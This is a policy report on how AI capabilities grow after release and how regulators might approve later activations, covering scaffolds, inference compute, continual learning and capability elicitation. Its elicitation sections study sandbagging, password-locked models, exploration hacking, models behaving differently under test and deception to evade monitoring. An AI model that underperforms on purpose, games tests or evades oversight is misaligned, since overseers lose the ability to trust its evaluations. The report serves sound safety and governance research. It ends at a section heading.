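*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of techniques. To compare the techniques, it estimates each one's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

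| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model learns to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and translator | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; about 1 (no gain) on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | The prompt includes examples of step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
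| Scaffolding | A program has the model try actions, reflect on failures and search for a better route | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Selection | A second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Over 26 on maths problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains on its own solutions to coding puzzles, after a program has checked them | Over 22 on a programming test | 0.04% | Unchanged |

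More computing time per answer can count as a sixth kind, though the prompting, scaffolding and selection examples also depend on it.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many organisations that cannot afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one.

Step-by-step prompting illustrates the calculation. Google had trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same amount of text, so training compute grew in proportion to size. On school maths problems, the smaller version with step-by-step prompting scored higher than the larger one without it. Achieving the same improvement through training alone would therefore have taken at least about 9 times as much compute (540/62).

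That figure is probably too high, because the larger PaLM had too little training data for its size and underperformed as a result. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models. They ran no experiments of their own, and inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. The measure also becomes unreliable where extra training barely helps. One estimate, for fine-tuning on mathematical papers with a majority vote among answers, came to 1.2 million. The estimates are best read as rough orders of magnitude for particular tasks.

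Even a modest gain matters for rules based on training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then finds an enhancement with a gain of 5. On the tasks it helps with, the model should now perform like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. But if the enhancement needed fine-tuning that used 1% of the original compute, the model's total would rise only to 2.02 × 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would leave fine-tuning out of the total because it usually uses little compute and other companies repeat it many times on the same model. They are right that counting it would change little, and they recommend using thresholds only as a first filter before testing the model.

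A larger gain came from *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's first such model, o1, with its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. The gain was about 9 on difficult science questions. Estimates across several pairs of models and tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built from. The comparison also combines the effect of the training with the effect of spending longer on each answer. The two seemed to contribute about equally for Anthropic's models.

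### The same model with more computing time

The effect of computing time is easier to isolate, since testers can keep the same weights and scaffold and raise only the limit on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at AISI with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

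| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

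The gains in the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a test where computing time makes little difference, because its limit rose more than 600-fold.

The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the models varied widely. The scoring was also lenient, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, but 8.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer network often gets such feedback, because the attack either works or fails, while a student with a hard question rarely does.

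AISI found much larger effects in cybersecurity. It measured each model's *time horizon*, defined here as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14, so a tester who stopped at the lower limit would have missed most of what those models could already do.

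Such gains can also become available without anyone improving the model. As the price of computing falls, a task that costs too much to attempt at release may become affordable a year later.

### The same model with different software around it

Several studies have kept the model the same and changed its scaffold or settings. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard on which teams enter systems that repair faults in real software. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) concerns puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares its general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding products in *Measuring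 time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

| Source | Held fixed | Result | What else could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Model name, 500 tasks, marking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 to 317 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it had | Skill and effort of each team, date of entry, version of the model |
| Starace | Model, tasks, number of attempts | Up to 28 points between three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 | One scaffold had different tools; the gap was 14 points if technical errors counted as failures |
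| OpenAI | Model, games | GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings on | The developer chose the settings and ran the test |
| METR | Model, tasks, initial token limit | No significant difference for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 | The coding products are mostly for use with a person, who was absent here |

The leaderboard comes closest to a record of one model improving after release. Three entries submitted on different dates, all listed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same scaffold, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the leaderboard's labels are inconsistent, so new weights may explain part of the difference.

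OpenAI's result, by contrast, shows that the official test understated the performance customers could already buy. The benchmark's official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The two settings, which ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product already used, preserved the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary. The gap was still large with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard software, while Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports 99.9% with software designed for OpenAI's models. Neutral software is fairer for comparing developers, but an authority approving a product should test it with the software its customers will use.

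METR's finding seems to conflict with the others, and with *SWE Atlas* (2026), in which the same coding products did notably better than a minimal scaffold. Much of the disagreement is probably because METR's own scaffolds were already good. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models can improve a scaffold, supports this explanation. On its general-assistant tasks, the average gain was 0.31 when starting from a bare scaffold that scored zero, 0.16 from one that scored 0.475, and only 0.02 from one that scored 0.596. An approver should therefore expect smaller gains after release if the developer has already tried hard to get the best from its model.

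Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. GPT-5.5's gap was at most 6 points. A single allowance for later scaffolds would therefore be too small for some models and too large for others.

AI models can also help improve other models. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents fine-tuned models that had been through only the first stage of training. After one hour, the average score had risen from 7.5% to between 10% and 12%, and one agent was still making progress at ten hours. Many runs ended without a usable model, but as agents improve, someone with little expertise may be able to use them to add a capability to a model that an authority examined a year earlier.

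### Whether the original training sets a limit

If enhancements only bring out abilities that the original training put there, an authority could in principle estimate the most a model will gain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models carry digits in arithmetic, provides some evidence for this premise. Researchers could read the carried digits from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after the later stages of post-training, but the steps the model wrote down became more useful. One interpretation is that the later training drew on abilities the model already had. However, arithmetic is a narrow test, and the earlier version had already been through some fine-tuning, so the result does not show that the abilities came from the original training.

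Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply, either, so five enhancements with a gain of 5 each would not give a combined gain of 3,125. Davidson and colleagues describe a programming model whose developers added six techniques one at a time. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered the score when added.

Evidence is mixed on whether models keep improving as they are given more computing time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and found that two levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the much newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of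 the attack. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and most later ones kept improving.

A model's original training probably limits how much it can gain from prompting and computing time, since no prompt will turn a small model from 2020 into a leading one. But newer models often gain more from extra computing time, so the limit is hardest to find for the models that most need approval. A plateau with one method is also weak evidence of how much the next method will add.

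Tools weaken the argument further, because they can supply what the model lacks. Researchers connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory equipment, and the system could plan and carry out chemical syntheses, which no language model can do unaided. And if a developer keeps training a model after release, the original training no longer limits it much. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues left open whether these gains have an overall ceiling, and later measurements have not settled the question.

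### Safety buffers and developers' frameworks

When developers don't know how much a model could gain after release, they can leave room for later gains with a *safety buffer*. This is a gap between the level of capability that would be dangerous and the lower level at which protective measures begin.

AISI's time horizons illustrate how large the buffer may need to be. Suppose an authority is worried about models that can complete 14-hour cyber tasks, but can test with only 2.5 million tokens. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours at that limit and 14 hours at 50 million tokens, so protective measures should begin when a model reaches 2 hours in the authority's tests. If the authority tested at 50 million tokens, it could use a smaller buffer, but would still need some allowance for better scaffolds and tools. Too large a buffer would restrict models that would never have become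 dangerous.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can stop a risky enhancement. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy built a buffer into its scoring. A model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. This made the test more sensitive, but the right percentages depended on how much later methods would improve a model's performance, which nobody knew.

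*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They said that thresholds should include safety margins and that companies should update their protections when scaffolding improves, even if the model stays the same.

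Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that covers thresholds, and a framework that combined every company's best practices would have scored only 39% there. These scores cover much more than gains after release, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and a buffer is of little use without that definition.

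### Models that learn while in use

All these measurements depend on the model staying the same while testers examine it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. With *continual learning*, the weights keep changing as people use the model, so the version in use soon differs from the one that was tested.

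Learning that changes a model's weights differs from the memory features of current chatbots, which store notes about a user and add them to the model's input without changing its weights. A developer can delete a note that causes trouble, but there is no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from the weights.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) found that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use. The Oxford article, published a month later, judged that such models were still fairly far off. The leading models of late 2026 are still released as numbered versions. For example, Anthropic replaced its earlier Fable models with version 5.2 in November. Numbered releases are consistent with weights that stay fixed between versions, but they do not prove it. Some narrower products already change much faster. In 2025,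 Cursor was updating the model behind one of its coding tools several times a day, which would leave no time for an outside test of each version.

The Oxford article gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving way usually pleases the user, so it refuses less often. The original test of its refusals is then out of date, even though nobody has attacked the assistant or decided to loosen its safeguards. Testing it constantly may not solve the problem, because the assistant could learn from the tests and become better at passing them.

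Continual learning would also weaken approval of a developer's procedures. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use of a model gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The developer understands such risks but did not make the change, and the agent made it without understanding it.

One proposed remedy is to limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and to test it again once it passes that limit. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts that govern safety separate from those that change. None of these methods is fully developed. A limit on drift would need to measure changes by how dangerous they are, because a small change in the weights can remove a model's refusals. A developer could keep a copy of the tested weights and restore it when necessary, but users would lose everything the model had learned since.

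## Experiments on finding capabilities that a model does not show

Some apparent gains after release may be abilities that the model already had and the tests missed. If a model fails to find the flaws in a piece of software, it may be unable to find them, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same score. The risks differ because someone with few resources may be able to draw out a latent capability, while teaching a new one takes more data and computing.

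*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of exhibiting and possessing a capability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. The prompt must not supply the capability itself. For example, it may ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. To prove that a model does not possess a capability, testers would have to rule out every reasonable prompt.

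*Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a claim about a model's capabilities as a claim about the test setup if it omits the method of *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities only if the model cooperates.

Testers can try their method on a model known to have the ability, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls a positive control. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and its method never gives a false alarm. If the method finds the ability in nine out of ten models known to have it, then finding nothing in the new model lowers the chance to about 2%. If the method finds it in only five out of ten, the chance is still about 11%. These figures assume that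 the reference models resemble the one being tested.

### Models locked with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers had the password, they knew how well each model could perform, and could measure how much of that performance an evaluator without the password could recover.

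The locked models came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families and had about 7 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained them further on correct answers to some of the problems and tested them on others:

| Task | Correct examples needed | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Nearly all |
| Mathematics | Often one | Nearly all |
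| Explaining the mistake in faulty code | Few | Well short of the level with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions | A few hundred | Nearly all |

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so each example probably gives the model less to learn from than a worked solution would. The shortfall on faulty code probably arose because the locked ability was better than the evaluators' reference answers, so training a model to imitate those answers could not fully restore it.

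Training on one group of problems often unlocked the others too, even when the researchers had locked each group with its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked ones was much less effective at unlocking them.

Recovery was also worse when the examples were poor. When the examples were answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their real level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model.

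Evaluators who have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training rewards the right ones. This often recovered most of the locked performance in coding. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that training rarely had a correct solution to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some locked models resisted reinforcement learning altogether, although training on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

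These failures matter for approval because an authority has most reason to worry about abilities beyond those of human experts, and nobody can write good examples of those. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that elicitation without known correct answers can fail without anyone noticing, and that standard benchmarks will probably make such methods look better than they are.

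In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the 2024 study, a co-author concluded that further training unlocks these models "very easily", and took this as a slight reason to worry less about models that deliberately underperform. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the evaluators knew that every model was locked, and a regulator wouldn't know whether a model was.

### Testers who did not know which models were locked

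In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage. Researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-answer. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

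| | Before the testers could train the models | After they could |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 more |
| Underperforming models identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models cleared | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have produced two or three correct verdicts on average. In the first phase, the testers were confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was one of the two that were underperforming.

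The testers were also 95% sure that one honest model was underperforming. It was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trustworthy reference, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. An authority could easily make the same error with a large but mediocre product. However, the testers probably overstated their confidence because the rules of the game rewarded doing so.

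Training on a single correct example was the most useful method. It exposed the underperforming model that the testers had cleared in the first phase. They ran out of time before trying it on the one task where the other model underperformed, but later analysis showed that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13, so much of the gain must have come from something other than unlocking.

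The method also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions, so it is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. This is less of a problem for an approval than for the game, because an authority mainly needs to know how well the model can perform, not why it did badly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now, but caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

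### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

If a model does well after further training, a developer can object that the training taught it the skill. One way to test this is to measure how much the model had to learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the performance gap between a model fresh from pre-training and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. So few weights can hardly contain a new skill, which suggests that most of the ability was already there.

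Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called *excess description length*. Each time the model meets a training example, they record how badly it predicted the correct answer, in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one in four costs 2 bits, and a near-certain answer costs almost nothing. The measure is:

excess description length = total cost during training − (number of examples × average cost per new example for the finished model)

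Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. One improves all at once after the first example, so its total loss is about 102 bits. Subtracting 100 bits, the total for 1,000 answers at 0.1 bits each, leaves an excess of about 2 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 1.05 bits per answer, so its total is 1,050 bits and its excess is 950. Both models have the same scores before and after, but the first almost certainly had the ability already.

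*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families and found that eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. This could help an authority distinguish an undetected capability from an added one. But the result depends on the training method, and the authority would still have to decide how many bits count as teaching.

A related technique has found tendencies that nobody planted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on open examples of a behaviour but let only a random fraction of the trainable weights change. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should need to change fewer weights to learn it.

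One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose weights are public. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the trainable weights, the false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The result depends on the fraction chosen, because the model learns none of the behaviours if too few weights can change and all of them if too many can.

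With this technique, testers do not need to find the triggering prompt, but they still have to guess which behaviour to look for. They also need another model or other behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues studied things the models could do but rarely did, rather than skills that nobody knew the models had. They did not compare the technique with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Looking inside the model

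*Interpretability* methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers, so in principle they could find an ability that no prompt brings out. In the auditing game, the testers used probes, which are small detectors like those in Anthropic's cybersecurity filter. They trained the probes to distinguish the internal activity of a model playing an honest character from that of a model playing a dishonest one.

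The probes gave clearly raised scores for the underperforming model that the testers wrongly cleared, so they did better than the behavioural tests in that case. They did not work on the other underperforming model, and they gave false alarms on two of the three honest ones. Comparing against a broader set of ordinary conversations would have prevented one of those false alarms. The testers did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, which seems reasonable given these results.

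Those counts are the closest thing to an error rate for this use of probes, but they are far too small to cite in a certificate. The project had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of testers. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from it.

After the game, the researchers also tried *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into many components that people can try to interpret. Some components looked suspicious, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. It is unclear whether the testers could have used the method during the game without wrongly flagging more of the honest models.

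Other results are more encouraging. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On three tasks where a model had been trained to keep a secret, this approach beat every other interpretability method tested. On two of them, it also matched or beat the best methods that use only the model's behaviour. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and reported the better result, so the scores somewhat overstate the method's performance.

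*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. At least on this benchmark, the most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under examination, rather than inspecting its internal workings.

Interpretability cannot yet show that a capability is absent, and there is a more basic reason for this. The probes in the auditing game looked for signs of deception. A model that has an ability nobody has prompted in the right way isn't deceiving anyone, so the probe has nothing to detect. To certify that an ability is absent, testers would need to know what it looks like inside a model and have good evidence that a model without that pattern can't do the task another way. For now, these methods can justify further testing, but finding nothing adds little to the case for approval.

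A certificate based on a clean result is also worth less if the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

### Planted and natural abilities

Nearly all this evidence comes from abilities or behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples.

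Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success at finding planted abilities that unlock easily is weak evidence of success with more capable models.

But planted abilities may also be harder to find. In the auditing game, one team tried to fool the other, as a dishonest developer might, so the game is a poor guide to finding abilities that a developer has overlooked. A model that decided for itself to underperform might also reveal this in its written reasoning, while a model with a planted ability could underperform without such reasoning.

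The results also depend on how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the training recipe affects what researchers can conclude about interpretability methods. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. An authority therefore cannot apply a detection rate from these experiments to a product.

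A better test would use abilities that users discovered after a model's release. Testers who had not heard of these discoveries could examine the original model with the methods available at the time, and the authority could count how often they found the abilities.

### Whether new abilities appear without warning

An authority might also try to predict an ability by studying smaller models, for instance before a developer replaces the model in an approved product with a larger one. Wei and colleagues cast doubt on this approach in 2022, when they described *emergent abilities*. In the definition quoted by *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), these abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance is no better than guessing up to a certain model size and then rises sharply.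 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric may create the jump. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right or wrong independently, steady progress on digits looks like this:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
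|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column for the first three models might conclude that the ability was missing, and then be surprised by the last two models. Someone who also saw the left-hand column would have had plenty of warning.

The reply is convincing about measurement but less reassuring about safety. An attack on a computer network usually needs every step to work, so the right-hand column is a closer measure of the danger. A smooth metric can help an authority anticipate the ability, but the ability may still become usable quite suddenly.

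Later work has shifted the dispute from a model's size to its *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a proposal by Du and colleagues to call an ability emergent if it appears only in models with a lower loss. It also describes how Lu and colleagues instead attribute the supposed new abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a similar measure of text prediction and the test scores of 31 models. That is a strong correlation for overall ability, but it doesn't show when a particular skill will appear.

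Forecasts for individual tasks have been much less dependable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

The best recent evidence is more hopeful. If small models all score near zero, there is no trend to extend, so van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models then start to score, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the size of the hint. In its simplest form, the researchers' formula is:

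accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

*C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, *H* is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the results of small models that were given hints, then set *H* to zero to forecast how well a large model will do without a hint.

One experiment used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much computing. The larger model solved 25.9% of a set of school maths problems, and the forecast was within 3 points. The usual method, using the same small models, gave a forecast that was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

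A forecast with an error of 4 points would be accurate enough to use in an approval, for example to decide when a developer must run a full set of dangerous-capability tests. But the method needs a family of similarly trained models and, in most versions, a worked solution to every problem. It also forecasts scores only on existing tests, so it does not help identify missing ones.

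## What an approval for later activation would have to contain

No authority appears to have approved a general-purpose model together with its later activations, but other regimes already use most of the elements such an approval would need. The most complete design is *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes certifying frontier models roughly as the FAA certifies types of aircraft. The regulator would set requirements while the developer was training the model, and the developer would run an agreed experiment to meet each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a *model deployment card* listing the only conditions under which the developer could legally deploy it. An approval for later activation would have to extend such a card to conditions that do not exist yet.

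### An identifier for weights and safeguards

The UN's RXSWIN identifier links a car's software to its approvals. The equivalent for an AI service would have to cover the weights, the classifiers and the scores at which they block a request, the system prompt, the tools, the limit on computing per answer and the fallback model. Separate identifiers for the weights and the safeguards would be better, so that a new classifier setting would not cast doubt on earlier tests of the model's abilities.

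The authority can't inspect a model on a developer's servers the way an inspector can read a car's software through its diagnostic port, so it depends on the developer's word about what is running. *Certified Safe* uses the term *model substitution* for the danger that a firm gets one model certified and deploys another. It lists this among the problems that most need further work, and says it is unclear whether compulsory model IDs would stop a dishonest firm. The authority could send the same questions to the public service and to its own copy of the approved model, then compare the answers. This would probably expose a completely different model but not a subtle change, because even the same model's answers vary.

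### Tests with the capability switched on

RDW tested Tesla's system switched on before ordinary owners had it, and an AI authority could do the same with a gated capability. *Certified Safe* recommends that testers draw out the model's worst behaviour using the methods available in the planned deployment, including fine-tuning if customers will be able to fine-tune. For a later activation, the tests would have to match the final deployment. If the developer plans to let the model work for a day with a set of hacking tools, an hour's test without tools provides little evidence.

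Testers can try only some of a general model's tasks, whereas a driver-assistance function has just one. Testing models one at a time can also miss risks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a developer that has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but together they could be dangerous. An approval should therefore state which tools, companion models and computing limits the testers used, and anything beyond those should count as untested.

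### Permitted changes without an intended use

The FDA keeps every planned change within the device's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no intended use to set that limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers would struggle to foresee a model's uses because AI may open up entirely new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity.

The best substitute is probably a description of the conditions of use. *Certified Safe* borrows this idea from aviation, where different categories of aircraft face different rules. For example, a model that only a laboratory's trusted staff can use might face fewer requirements on bias. An activation approval could specify who may use the capability, on whose systems, with which tools and under what monitoring. It would then permit only changes within stated ranges, such as adding more users of the same kind or extending a time limit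 to a length the testers had already tried.

A developer can check many of these conditions automatically, so they are easier to enforce than a purpose. But they don't limit what the model can do for a user who meets them. The approval also needs to list abilities that would end it if the model turned out to have them, such as the ability to help with biological weapons in a model approved for network defence.

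The list of permitted changes should generally exclude retraining, because it can produce unplanned abilities, as in the FDA's example of the patient monitor. *Certified Safe* would let a developer fine-tune a deployed model to fix a vulnerability and retest a sample of its behaviour while people keep using it. This makes sense for a repair, because waiting leaves the flaw open, but much less sense for an activation, because the existing safeguards stay in place during the wait.

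### Acceptance criteria

In older industries, a criterion can be a number based on long experience. The FAA, for example, allows a commercial space launch no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from debris, toxic release and blast, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. *Certified Safe* considers similar precision unrealistic for frontier AI because nobody has comparable records of its harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on draft American legislation, finds that the necessary evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors do not exist yet.

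The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill revised since its introduction in July, originally treated risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer and an official could apply that standard to the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

Criteria for an activation would have to be narrower and limited to what testers can measure, such as how often a filter lets a prohibited request through or how long the off-switch takes to work. These measures are only proxies for safety, so a product could meet all the criteria and still do harm.

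### Staged exposure, monitoring and rollback

Releasing a feature to a few users first works well for catching faults that appear quickly, such as crashes. Misuse of an AI model may stay hidden for longer, because the harm happens on somebody else's computer and the victim may take months to notice. A two-week limited release would probably miss a slow theft of data.

Monitoring has to catch warning signs as well as harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Three of the four kinds of incident can qualify without any harm, including unauthorised access to a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

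Rollback is less effective for an AI model than for a route planner. Restoring a stricter classifier stops new answers, but users keep the instructions and attack code they already received. The early stages should therefore be small enough that the authority could tolerate their effects being permanent.

### Triggers for a fresh approval

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification fits activation well because it concerns how a developer deploys a model, not how much the developer retrains it. The bill gives the examples of letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. But the definition is partly circular, since a change counts only if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A Commerce Department official would have to write more precise criteria within 180 days of enactment.

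Some triggers do not depend on the developer's actions. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating the risk assessment whenever significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. A published jailbreak, a better scaffold or a sharp fall in the price of computing can make an approval out of date even if the product has not changed.

Because nobody may notice when this happens, the approval should also expire on a fixed date. *Certified Safe* favors periodic tests with the latest elicitation methods over regular renewal. Such tests could also work, but only if a late or failed test automatically suspended the approval. An expiry date gives the developer a stronger reason to finish the tests on time.

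### A worked plan: from 100 organisations to 10,000

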